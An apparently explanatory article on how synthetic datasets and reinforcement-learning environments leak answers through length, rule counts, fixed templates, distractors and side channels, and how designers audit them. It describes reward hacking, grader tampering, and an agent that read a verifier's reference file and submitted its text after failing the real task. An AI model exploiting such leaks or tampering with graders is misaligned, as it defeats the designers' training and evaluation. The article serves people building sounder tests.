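# How synthetic data and training environments leak their answers, and how designers audit them

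## What does it mean for a generator to leak the answer?

Synthetic data is training or test material produced by a program or an AI model rather than collected from people. A short program can produce any number of arithmetic problems by filling a template with random numbers and computing the solutions. A language model can similarly produce exam questions, dialogues or computer code with planted faults. The program or model that produces the items is the *generator*. The *data-generating process* consists of the generator, its random draws and any later filtering, which together determine which items reach the trained model and in what form.

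Synthetic data and training environments have regularities that nobody intended. Puzzles whose answer is "yes" may be longer than the rest, or the answer key may sit in a folder that the model can open. A *leak* is a regularity left by the data-generating process that helps a model predict the answer or earn the reward without doing the intended work. A test with a leak overstates what a model can do. Training on leaky data can be worse, because the model may learn to use the leak instead of learning the skill.

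### Generators inside reinforcement learning

Many generators produce tasks for *reinforcement learning*. The model being trained, called the *policy*, attempts the tasks and receives a number, the *reward*, for each attempt. An update then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the *verifier* checks each answer and returns the reward, though sometimes another model fills this role. The *gold answer* is the reference solution that the verifier checks attempts against.

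*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 training environments of this sort, each with an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. In the sorting environment, the template is an instruction to sort a list of numbers in ascending order, the generator draws the list, and the verifier compares the policy's output with that of an ordinary sorting program. Longer lists make harder problems. Such environments are attractive because they can produce a large supply of problems. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 100 generators and verifiers and describes the resulting training data as "virtually infinite".

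In the notation of *ReSyn* (2026), a system that creates training environments automatically, a training step starts with a question Q. The policy samples a group of candidate answers, the verifier V gives each answer a the reward V(a), which is 1 or 0, and the update pushes the policy towards the answers that earned 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes the popular update rule GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which weights each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the step.

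That arithmetic doesn't depend on how the policy arrived at an answer. A correct guess based on the length of the question gets the same +1.73 as a careful derivation, and the verifier's verdict on the answer is correct in both cases. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as an error only if the designer meant the reward to track valid reasoning. *Reward hacking* means earning high reward without doing what the designer wanted, and exploiting a leak is one way to do it.

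Generators are prone to leaks partly because many of them start with the answer. Zeng and colleagues, for example, describe making a Sudoku puzzle by masking cells in a finished grid, so the environment never has to solve one. But when the answer comes first, any later choice that depends on it, such as how much text to write or which facts to include, can leave clues to the answer in the item, as happens in generated logic problems.

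### A definition with a judgement inside it

Data miners used the term "leakage" before language models became important. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defined it as the introduction of information about the target, the quantity a model has to predict, that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The paper drew on industry projects and public contests such as the INFORMS 2010 Data Mining Challenge. Its definition is awkward because it depends on what counts as legitimate.

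A more formal version takes it apart. Let X be everything the model can see when it answers, let Y be the correct answer, and let f(X) be some feature of what the model sees, such as the number of words. The feature is a leak if

- it is informative about the answer, so that I(f(X);Y) > 0, and
- the model can read it without the computation that the task exists to require.

The *mutual information* I(f(X);Y) between feature and answer is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the two are independent.

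Informativeness alone cannot define a leak. In a well-posed problem the item determines the answer, so the correct solution procedure is itself the most informative feature of the item. Mutual information does not account for how hard a feature is to compute. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) illustrates this with encryption. Encrypting a sentence does not change its mutual information with the label, but it makes the label much harder to predict. The paper instead measures how much information a particular family of models, V, can extract. If V is too weak to reason, for instance because its models only count words, then any information it extracts can be obtained without reasoning.

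That helps, but someone still has to choose V, and a simple feature can be a legitimate one. In a dataset of hate speech, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the full posts gave BERT, an early language model, 0.724 bits about the label, and that 50 potentially offensive words alone gave it 0.490. This is probably a leak if the designer wanted a model that can tell abuse from other uses of the same words, but not if the designer wanted a slur filter. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) draws the same contrast between tasks. A sentiment model should learn that "happy" goes with positive reviews, but a model of logical deduction should not rely on the number of rules in a problem, even when that number predicts the answer.

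Researchers do not share one standard for deciding what counts as a leak. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found four grounds for calling a correlation spurious: it fails to generalise to new data (44% of papers), it is irrelevant to the task (36%), a human would not use it (18%), or it does harm. For tests of AI models, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Background* page on cheating bases its standard on what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. The same standard suits training environments, so a designer who has never said what work a task should require has no firm basis for calling anything in it a leak.

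A leak is a property of the data, and a model that learns to use it in place of the intended reasoning has learned a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its usual form with a toy experiment, in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes were elsewhere, because it had learned to use location. A rule based on shape would also have worked on the training data, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network could not have inferred from the pictures which rule was intended, because that is, as Geirhos and colleagues put it, "in the eye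 of the beholder".

Their experiment also shows why leaks in generated data are easy to miss. The standard check is to test a trained model on fresh items from the same source as its training data. If that source is a leaky generator, the fresh items contain the same leak, so a model that relies on the shortcut still passes.

### How much a weak cue is worth

Suppose a generator writes yes/no questions, and half of the answers are yes. If 70% of the "yes" questions are long but only 30% of the "no" questions are, a model can ignore the content and still get 70% right by answering yes to every long question and no to every short one.

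The same cue, length, provides only about 0.12 bits of information about the answer. Before the model sees anything, its uncertainty about a balanced yes/no answer is 1 bit. A long item has the answer yes with probability 0.7, which leaves −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.88 bits, and by symmetry a short item leaves the same. Someone who saw only the 0.12-bit figure might approve the dataset, even though the cue allows accuracy 20 percentage points above chance.

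Combining several weak cues can predict the answer better than using one alone. Suppose the items have two more features that are each right 70% of the time, and that the three cues err independently once the answer is fixed. A majority vote is right when all three cues are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. Five such cues would give 83.7%. The gain depends on the cues being independent. Word count, character count and sentence count measure nearly the same thing, so a vote among them gains little. With independent cues, a policy in RLVR could earn an average reward of 0.784 instead of 0.5 without solving any items.

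### Where leaks sit

Some leaks are in the text of the item, and they can be blatant. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes tasks in which a model had to write a program that provably met a written specification. One specification included a helper function that computed the required output, so a program that just called the helper could earn full reward. Other leaks consist of many small cues in the wording. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on features such as word and word-pair counts from 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. The classifiers could not do the reasoning being tested, yet on several benchmarks they predicted the correct answers well above chance. On others they did no better than guessing.

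The files and feedback around an item can also leak the answer. These leaks matter most for *agents*, models that act through tools such as a command line. An agent's attempt leaves a *trajectory*, the full record of its actions and the environment's replies. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model across 147 environments and audited them throughout the run. In 60 environments, they found some form of the reference reaching the model, most often through feedback text, metadata attached to a tool's result, or error messages. Code repositories can also contain leftover solutions. Zarov and colleagues concluded, "Every model-visible channel is a leak channel", which is why X is defined above as everything the model can see, not just the question.

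NIST defines a *side channel* in computer security as a way for an attacker to infer a secret from incidental properties of a running program, such as its execution time or power consumption. In a training environment, the secret is the gold answer, and a side channel is any route other than the task itself by which information about the answer reaches the model.

Finally, the distribution of answers or inputs can leak the answer even when each individual item is sound. If 90% of the answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 90%. The score earned by giving the same response to every item is the *constant-answer floor*. In one of the environments that Zarov and colleagues audited, failure was the expected outcome for 93% of the visible cases of one type. Inputs can also be so predictable that a table of stored outputs can replace a working program.

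The formal definition doesn't cover skewed answers well. A constant response uses no feature of X, so its mutual information with the answer is zero, however well it scores. The skew instead lowers the entropy of Y, from 1 bit for an even split between two answers to about 0.47 bits for a 90/10 split. An audit therefore has to compare the score of the best constant answer with the score the designer assumed was chance, separately from any search for informative features.

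### Three neighbouring faults

*Memorised test items* also produce scores without the intended work, but the information is already in the model's weights from earlier training. Memorisation helps with particular items the model has seen before, while a leak can help even with newly generated ones. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, makes the same distinction, noting that an agent can pick up a solution during a test even when the test is newer than the model. Memorisation and leaks are harder to separate when a generator draws on real history. In a cricket-betting environment, Zarov and colleagues saw the policy's bets win 61.8% of the time against 57.5% for a calibrated market, which is consistent with remembered results. The memory is in the model, but the use of recognisable matches is part of the data-generating process, which designers can change. For a simulator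 of catastrophe insurance, the same team altered historical storms so that no season was identifiable.

*Random label errors* are wrong gold answers or wrong verdicts that follow no pattern. If a verifier accepts a share p of wrong answers and rejects a share q of right ones at random, Gupta and Joshi show that the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − p − q, but the errors give the policy no pattern to learn. In one study they cite, a Qwen model still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test when the rewards on 40% of questions were flipped, against 75.85% with clean rewards, though a Llama model collapsed at 30%. A borderline case is a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. This looks like sloppy labelling, but it follows a rule that a policy could learn. Exploiting the rule would save almost no work on most problems, because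 getting within one of a number that large takes nearly the whole computation. It would be worth exploiting in a counting task where the last unit is the hard part.

*Tampering with the grader* means changing the verifier, or something it relies on, so that it rewards a bad attempt. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, draw a related distinction between solution contamination, where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring. Sometimes a single misplaced file allows both leaking and tampering. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to recover the text of a news ticker from a video, but could also read the file containing the verifier's reference text. The agent found and read the file while inspecting the environment, but still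 tried to recover the text from the video. Its reconstruction reached a similarity of 0.368 against a required 0.85, and it then submitted the text from the file. This was a leak rather than tampering because the verifier correctly judged that the submission matched the reference. If the agent had also been able to write to the file, it could have tampered by replacing the reference with its own failed reconstruction. Zarov and colleagues keep reference answers on a server outside the agent's workspace, so the agent can't read or overwrite them.

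## Why do generated reasoning problems carry clues to their own answers?

A program that generates reasoning problems samples questions and answers in some order, discards the items it can't use, and puts the rest into words. Any of these steps can link the answer to something much simpler than the reasoning, even when every problem is well posed and every gold answer is correct. The clearest demonstration, from 2022, used BERT, a model far smaller than current ones. But much of what it showed concerns the generators rather than the model, and an October 2026 audit found related faults in a popular test of causal reasoning.

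### Two ways to draw the same puzzle

Each puzzle in Zhang and colleagues' SimpleLogic has some facts, some rules and a query. In one, the facts are that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the query is whether she is dull. The several dozen rules include "If lonely, then tame", "If tame, then friendly" and "If friendly, then dull", so the answer is true. If no chain of rules led from the facts to the query, the answer would be false. The adjectives' usual meanings don't matter, and the wording follows a fixed template.

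*Forward chaining* reliably solves such a puzzle. It applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The *depth* of a true query is the number of steps in its shallowest proof, which is three for Alice. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that each middle layer performed one round of forward chaining, and this version solved every puzzle up to depth 10. So if a trained BERT fails to learn the procedure, the reason is not a lack of capacity.

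Drawing puzzles uniformly at random is no use, because over 99.99% of them would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, the most that SimpleLogic allows. Zhang and colleagues compared two other samplers. *Rule-priority* sampling draws the question first:

1. Draw the number of adjectives (5 to 30), the number of facts, and the number of rules (up to four times the number of adjectives).
2. Fill in the facts and rules at random, with one to three conditions per rule.
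3. Pick a query at random and compute its label by forward chaining.

*Label-priority* sampling starts from the answer:

1. Draw the number of adjectives and the number of rules, and arrange the adjectives in layers.
2. Label each adjective true or false at random.
3. For each adjective above the first layer, write a rule that derives it from one to three adjectives with the same label in the layer below.
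4. Add random rules until there are enough, discarding any that would derive a false adjective from true ones alone.
5. Take the true adjectives in the first layer as the facts, pick a query, and look up its label.

Both samplers can produce any puzzle in the space, and the correct procedure is the same for both. For each sampler, Zhang and colleagues collected 80,000 puzzles at each depth from 0 to 6 and trained one BERT on them. The models' accuracy on held-out puzzles, in percent, was as follows:

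| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

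Each model is nearly perfect on puzzles from its own sampler. At depth 2, the model trained on label-priority data scores 99.9% on its own test set and 53.0% on the other, which is close to chance. On that other set, its accuracy is lowest at depth 2 and climbs to 69.2% at depth 6. The model seems to have learned something other than forward chaining, and it happens to be right more often on deep puzzles. A model that had learned forward chaining but could run only a few rounds would get steadily worse with depth.

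Training on data from both samplers fixed the problem only for those two samplers. A BERT trained on the mixture scored at least 95.6% at every depth on a mixed test set. Zhang and colleagues then adjusted label-priority sampling slightly so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs. Accuracy on the new puzzles fell to 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6.

Step 4 of label-priority sampling has to discard random rules that contradict the labels, and this unintentionally leaves a clue. Suppose half of the adjectives are true. The sampler discards a random rule that concludes a false adjective if all the rule's conditions are true, which happens about half the time with one condition, a quarter of the time with two and an eighth with three. On average, it discards about 29% of the random rules that conclude false adjectives and none of those that conclude true ones. About 59% of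 the surviving random rules therefore conclude something true, so a model can improve on guessing by counting the rules that conclude the queried adjective, without following any of them. Zhang and colleagues did not test this cue, so nobody knows whether BERT used it.

### Why more rules favour "true"

They did test a simpler one, the total number of rules. Adding a rule to a set of facts and rules can create new proofs but can't invalidate existing ones, a property logicians call *monotonicity*. When a sampler draws rules at random, a random query is therefore more likely to be true if there are more rules. In the rule-priority data, the query is true in about half of the puzzles with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80.

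Other counts behave similarly. More facts also favour "true". Longer rules favour "false", because a rule with three conditions is harder to set off than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues captured this with a *branching factor*, the average number of adjectives per statement:

b = (F + total length of all rules) / (F + R)

Here F is the number of facts, R is the number of rules, and each fact counts as a statement of length one. The larger b is, the less likely the query is to be true. Few designers would think to check for this correlation, and a model can combine b with the other counts into cues that are even harder to identify.

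Zhang and colleagues argue that such cues exist in any dataset not built adversarially, and they found the rule-count cue under both samplers and under uniform sampling. The argument from monotonicity is solid when the sampler draws the rules first, but weaker when it assigns the answer before drawing the rules. Label-priority sampling, as published, sets the number of rules before it assigns any labels, so the two ought to start out nearly independent, yet problems with more rules were still more often "true" in that data.

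Selecting puzzles by depth may be a source of the leak. A query's depth depends on both the rules and the label, so keeping a fixed quota of puzzles at each depth can create a correlation between the rules and the label that did not exist before. If so, the filtering added the leak, and reading the sampler's code would not have revealed it.

### The price of balancing a cue away

To find out whether BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the rule-priority data so that about half of the puzzles were true at each rule count. They generated 5.6 million puzzles, ten times as many as they needed, and discarded most of them in a way that kept the original spread of rule counts. Deleting puzzles from the original data until the answers balanced would have changed that spread, leaving only 339 of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules but 6,822 of the 6,860 with 38. They balanced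 only the puzzles with up to 80 rules, which are 90% of the data, because going up to 110 would have meant generating more than 100 times as many puzzles as they kept.

The model trained on the original data did worse on the balanced puzzles, scoring 88.3% at depth 6 instead of 95.5%, so it had relied on the rule count or on something that varies with it. The model trained on the balanced data transferred better, scoring 68.1% on label-priority puzzles of depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on the original data. Most of the gap between the two samplers remained.

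Removing several cues at once costs much more. Suppose that a share p of the puzzles with some feature are true, where p is more than half. Balancing keeps all of the false ones, a share 1 − p, and an equal number of true ones, so a share 2(1 − p) survives. To end up with as many puzzles as before, the generator has to produce k times as many, where

k = 1 / (2(1 − p)).

Zhang and colleagues worked this out for one combination of features in the rule-priority data.

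| Puzzles with | Share true (p) | Puzzles to generate per puzzle kept (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 |

These are lower bounds for the whole dataset, because other combinations may be even more lopsided. The work of removing features jointly grows roughly exponentially with the number of features, and since the possible features are countless, Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is infeasible.

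If the list includes enough features, they jointly determine the answer, so in the formula p becomes 1 and k becomes infinite. A dataset therefore can't be balanced on every feature, because the correct solution is itself a feature, but a designer only needs to balance the features that leak the answer. The argument also applies only to discarding puzzles from a fixed sampler, and gives little indication of how hard it would be to change the sampler.

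### Integrals made by differentiating

Symbolic integration is an even older case, in which the answers are formulas rather than "true" or "false". Integrating a formula is hard, but differentiating one is mechanical, so a generator can draw a random answer and differentiate it to get the problem. For example, differentiating the answer sin(x²) gives the problem "integrate 2x·cos(x²)". The x² inside the answer is still visible in the problem, which is a clue. But students learn to look for this clue when they integrate by substitution, so a model that uses it is arguably solving the problem as intended.

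Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on problems from three generators. The *backward* generator worked as just described. The *forward* generator drew random problems, passed them to the algebra program SymPy, and discarded those that SymPy could not integrate. The third generator used *integration by parts*. It drew two functions F and G, with derivatives f and g, and applied the identity

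∫Fg = FG − ∫fG.

If the dataset already contained the integral of fG, the generator used it to obtain the integral of Fg without outside help. The accuracies below are the percentages of problems for which at least one of the model's 50 best candidate answers was correct.

| Trained on | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
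| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Lample and Charton trace the failures to the structure of the data. Forward problems average 19 symbols and their solutions average 50, while backward problems average 70 symbols and their solutions average 21. A model trained on backward problems learns that integration tends to shorten an expression, which is false for forward problems. It fails on functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x), whose integral is a long sum that random generation would almost never produce.

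Length is a weaker clue here than the number of rules in a logic puzzle. The length of a problem doesn't reveal its integral, though knowing the likely length of the answer narrows the search. Some of the failure may also come from unfamiliarity, since the backward generator produces hardly any problems that look like x⁵ sin(x). The cross-generator scores don't separate these two explanations.

Discarding also shaped the forward data, because a forward dataset built with SymPy contains only problems that SymPy can integrate. SymPy could integrate only 30% of the backward test problems. The model still solved some problems that SymPy could not. Lample and Charton could not meaningfully compare it with commercial algebra programs on forward problems, because an algebra program had already solved all of them. They used 500 backward problems instead, and the model solved over 98% against 84.0%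 for Mathematica. Those problems had the same lopsided lengths as the backward training data, so the margin is partly due to the generator.

Mixing the three generators raised accuracy on forward problems to 94.3%. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) questions whether this fixes the overfitting or "simply encodes both sets of patterns". Lample and Charton's test sets can't distinguish between the two, because they come from the same three generators. That requires test problems from a different generator, like the adjusted sampler on which the mixed BERT failed.

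*The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) suggests what such a generator could add to integration problems. The forward and by-parts methods tend to pair short problems with long solutions or the reverse, although pairs of similar length are possible and arguably more common in practice. All three methods also produce many near-identical problems, some of which can end up in both the training set and the test set. Random generation is also very unlikely to produce some integrals with certain partial fractions that almost any algebra program can solve.

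*Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) describes a newer generator that writes an expression with unknown coefficients, then uses the Risch algorithm, a general method for integration, to find which coefficients make the expression integrable. The generator therefore doesn't have to start from a random answer or discard expressions because an algebra program failed to integrate them.

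### Fixed answers in a generator of causal questions

CLADDER, released in 2023, generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes each CLADDER item as combining a causal graph, a query, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns the graph and query into English. More than 20 other evaluations of language models have used CLADDER's data. A model can't have memorised freshly generated items. An earlier audit based on word and word-pair counts had also rated CLADDER among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new items and checked again for shortcuts.

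Many CLADDER items ask about an *average treatment effect*, meaning how much the chance of an outcome would change if someone intervened to switch a cause on. A typical item gives the chance of the outcome without the cause and then with it, and asks whether the intervention would increase that chance. Clarke and colleagues found that a solver can answer these items correctly almost every time by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", although some items list as many as seven probabilities. The same rule works for questions about the effect on those who received a treatment.

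Whether this is a shortcut depends on the graph. Write T for the treatment, Y for the outcome, and P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) for the chance of the outcome when someone imposes the treatment from outside. If nothing influences both T and Y, then

P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(T=0)) = P(Y=1 | T=1) − P(Y=1 | T=0),

so comparing the two stated probabilities is exactly the right method. This is still true when part of the effect runs through an intermediate variable. It stops being true when a third variable Z influences both T and Y. The effect is then an average over the values of Z:

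Σ P(z) × [P(Y=1 | T=1, z) − P(Y=1 | T=0, z)].

A drug that doctors give mainly to the very ill shows the difference. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill. Among mild cases, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among severe cases, 40% recover with it and 30% without it. The drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in both groups. But if severe cases make up 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients, 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 70% of untreated patients. Someone who compared only those two figures would conclude that the drug does harm.

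The two-number comparison almost always agrees with CLADDER's gold answers, so the generator must rarely produce items of this kind. Comparing two numbers is correct reasoning on some graphs and a shortcut on others, and a model's score hardly distinguishes the two.

The generator's code sets other answers more directly. In a *collision* graph, two variables both influence a third but not each other, so the true effect of one on the other is always zero. CLADDER's questions about *collider bias* test whether a model understands this. The program sets the answer from the wording alone. The answer to "does X affect Y" is always no, and the answer to "does X not affect Y" is always yes. Each item also displays a correlation, which the program computes but never uses to set the answer. A model can therefore answer these questions correctly by looking for the word "not", without understanding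 collision graphs.

The stories that supply the variables have a similar defect. Configuration files set the direction of each causal influence, and in the easy version of the data these directions are consistent across all 37 stories that use real words. Recognising the story is therefore often enough to predict the answer, whatever the probabilities are. The hard version is no less predictable, because it reverses the directions systematically.

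Clarke and colleagues believe that CLADDER's patterns come from the generation process itself, not from easily fixed design flaws. That seems too pessimistic for these two faults. A designer could draw the direction of each influence at random, and could ask the collider questions in the same words about graphs in which X does affect Y. Items in which the comparison misleads are rare, and fixing that would take more work, but a designer could generate such items on purpose.

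To test the cues in combination, Clarke and colleagues trained a *random forest*, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, products of pairs of them, and the presence of words such as "increase" and "not". It scored 87% overall. Clarke and colleagues call these features superficial, but that description fits the comparisons and products of probabilities less well than the length and wording, because those calculations are building blocks of the correct formulas.

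Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four open-weight language models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on public CLADDER data, training them to give only the answer. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52.1% and 63.9% on the new items. With 2,000 labelled examples all four passed 80%, and with 16,000 all four passed 94%. The smallest improved about as fast as the largest, which the team would not expect if the models were learning to reason. This evidence is only suggestive, because the correct method is often to compare two numbers, which a small model may learn as easily as a large one.

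### Whether frontier models took the shortcuts

Clarke and colleagues go further and conclude that frontier models most likely score high on CLADDER because they learned superficial patterns from CLADDER data in their training material. The results from the forest and the fine-tuned models show that this could happen, but the evidence that it did is mixed.

In one experiment on CLADDER, deleting the background conditions, the description of the graph, or both lowered five frontier models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, even though a causal calculation needs that text. Without the graph, the correct formula is strictly undetermined, but a reader can often guess it. A reader given only the chance of an outcome with and without its supposed cause would naturally assume that nothing else interferes, and in CLADDER that assumption usually leads to the gold answer. A model with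 a sound grasp of causal inference could therefore lose little accuracy as well. The result confirms that the graph seldom matters in CLADDER, but it does not show how the models reached their answers.

A harsher version removed the first probability, the second, or all of them, leaving most items without enough information to solve. Guessing would score 50%, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points higher. The collider questions explain a little of this surplus because they never needed their numbers. They make up 432 of the 9,866 items, so a model that answered all of them correctly and guessed the rest would score 52%. The fixed directions in the stories may account for more, because a model can guess the answer from general knowledge when a direction agrees with common sense. This leak inflates the scores, but a model can use it without earlier exposure to CLADDER.

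Clarke and colleagues also removed single tokens (words or word fragments) from questions about overall probabilities. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost never did after "hard" was removed from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question, it was right only 8% of the time. A sound calculation wouldn't depend on such small changes in wording, but the cues the forest uses can't explain the behaviour either, since the forest gets 94% of these questions right. The experiment appears to have used GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Turning that mode on raises its accuracy on this type of question from 74.9% to 99.1%.

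Reasoning produces a similar gain across the whole test, raising GPT-5.2's score from 76.3% to 91.7% and GPT-5.5's from 81.4% to 94.7%. The fine-tuned models did not need to reason to use whatever patterns they had learned, so a model that depended on the same patterns should not gain so much from reasoning. The scores for separate question types, in percent, also fit the shortcut explanation poorly.

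| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All types | 86.8 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

Two of the three models do badly on the collider questions. These should be the easiest if the models had absorbed CLADDER's patterns in training, because a single word determines the answer. Deterministic counterfactuals ask what would have happened if something had been different, in a setting without chance. The forest does no better than guessing on these, while the models score around 90%. These questions could contain subtler patterns that the forest's features miss, but nobody has identified any.

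The last piece of evidence comes from CounterBench, an independently made set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names and phrasing similar to CLADDER's. The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on it, where chance is 50%. Clarke and colleagues take this to mean that high CLADDER scores do not generalise. But the forest, which uses superficial features, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. The four open-weight models scored about 50.5% before fine-tuning and between 59.2% and 71.5% after training on 4,000 CLADDER examples. So patterns learned from CLADDER carry over to CounterBench, and commercial models that had learned them should also have scored above chance.

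Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models don't seem to rely on the same features as the forest or the fine-tuned models. This weakens their main conclusion more than they admit, because those simpler systems are their best evidence for what exposure to CLADDER does to a model.

The CounterBench scores are also suspiciously close together. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, got 48.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 52.1%. Models that far apart in ability seldom get such similar scores on a working test, even a very hard one. Language models can answer most of the questions, since a prompting method that builds up an inference in steps and backtracks from unpromising ones has reached 93% on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues used a prompt that asked for a one-word answer. If the models mostly gave the same word, or if the scoring program misread their replies, scores would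 be near 50% whatever the models could do, because half the correct answers are yes and half are no. Fine-tuning might then have helped partly by teaching the open-weight models to reply in the expected form. Each model's share of "yes" replies would show whether this happened, but the published scores do not include it.

More items like the drug example would test the shortcut explanation directly. Each would state that 50% of treated and 70% of untreated patients recover, give the figures for mild and severe cases, and ask whether the drug increases the chance of recovery. A model that had learned from CLADDER to compare the first two numbers would answer no, although the correct answer is yes.

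## What do machine-made wrong options give away?

A yes/no item such as CLADDER's consists of a question and a gold answer. A multiple-choice item also needs *distractors*, the wrong options, which can leak the answer too. Distractors have to be plausible, so generators usually make them by altering the correct answer or by asking a language model for something similar. Either way, the correct option is produced differently from the others, and a model can sometimes use the resulting differences to identify it without reading the question.

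### The option that resembles all the others

RAVEN, a set of generated visual puzzles from 2019, is the simplest case. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of drawings with the last one missing. The solver works out the rules of the grid and picks the missing drawing from eight options. The generator made each of the seven wrong options by changing one attribute of the correct drawing.

Suppose the correct option is a large black triangle. Three distractors change its shape, two change its size and two change its colour. Five of the eight options are then triangles, six are large and six are black. Someone who has never seen the grid can find the answer by combining the most common shape, size and colour.

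Hu and colleagues (2021) showed that neural networks learn this shortcut. Networks that saw only the eight options picked the correct one far more often than one time in eight. The team then built a generator that starts from the correct answer, picks three attributes, chooses one alternative value for each, and uses all eight combinations, such as large or small, black or grey, triangle or square. Each value appears in exactly four options, so none is more common than its alternative, and networks that saw only these options did about as well as guessing. The repair works because the set of eight would be the same whichever option was correct.

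In the original puzzles, the answer leaks through how the options relate to one another. No option looks suspicious on its own, so a test that scores them one at a time would miss the leak.

### The odd one out

TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, has the opposite fault, although people wrote its options by hand. Its makers wrote several true and false reference answers to each question to help grade free-form replies. As a result, many of the answers paraphrase one another. The makers then reused them as multiple-choice options, giving each question one true answer and four or five false ones.

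*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) describes two rules for choosing an answer without reading the question. The first is to eliminate options that mean the same thing, since only one option can be correct. If the options for the meaning of "Puff the Magic Dragon" include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana, a model can rule out both. The second is to pick the odd one out. On 256 questions, this rule alone scored 73%, compared with 22.4% for guessing, and the two together could in theory reach 79.6%. GPT-4 scored 60% when it came out.

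In *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's makers responded with a two-option version and compared models' scores on both versions to see whether models were using these rules. They reasoned that if the extra options gave useful clues, capable models would score higher with more of them. Nearly all models scored higher with two, so the makers concluded that models were not exploiting the leak to a significant extent.

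This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a guess is more likely to be right with two options than with five. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 75% with two options and 60% with five. If the odd-one-out rule made 45% of its guesses correct instead of 20%, the model would score 72.5% with five options, still below its two-option score.

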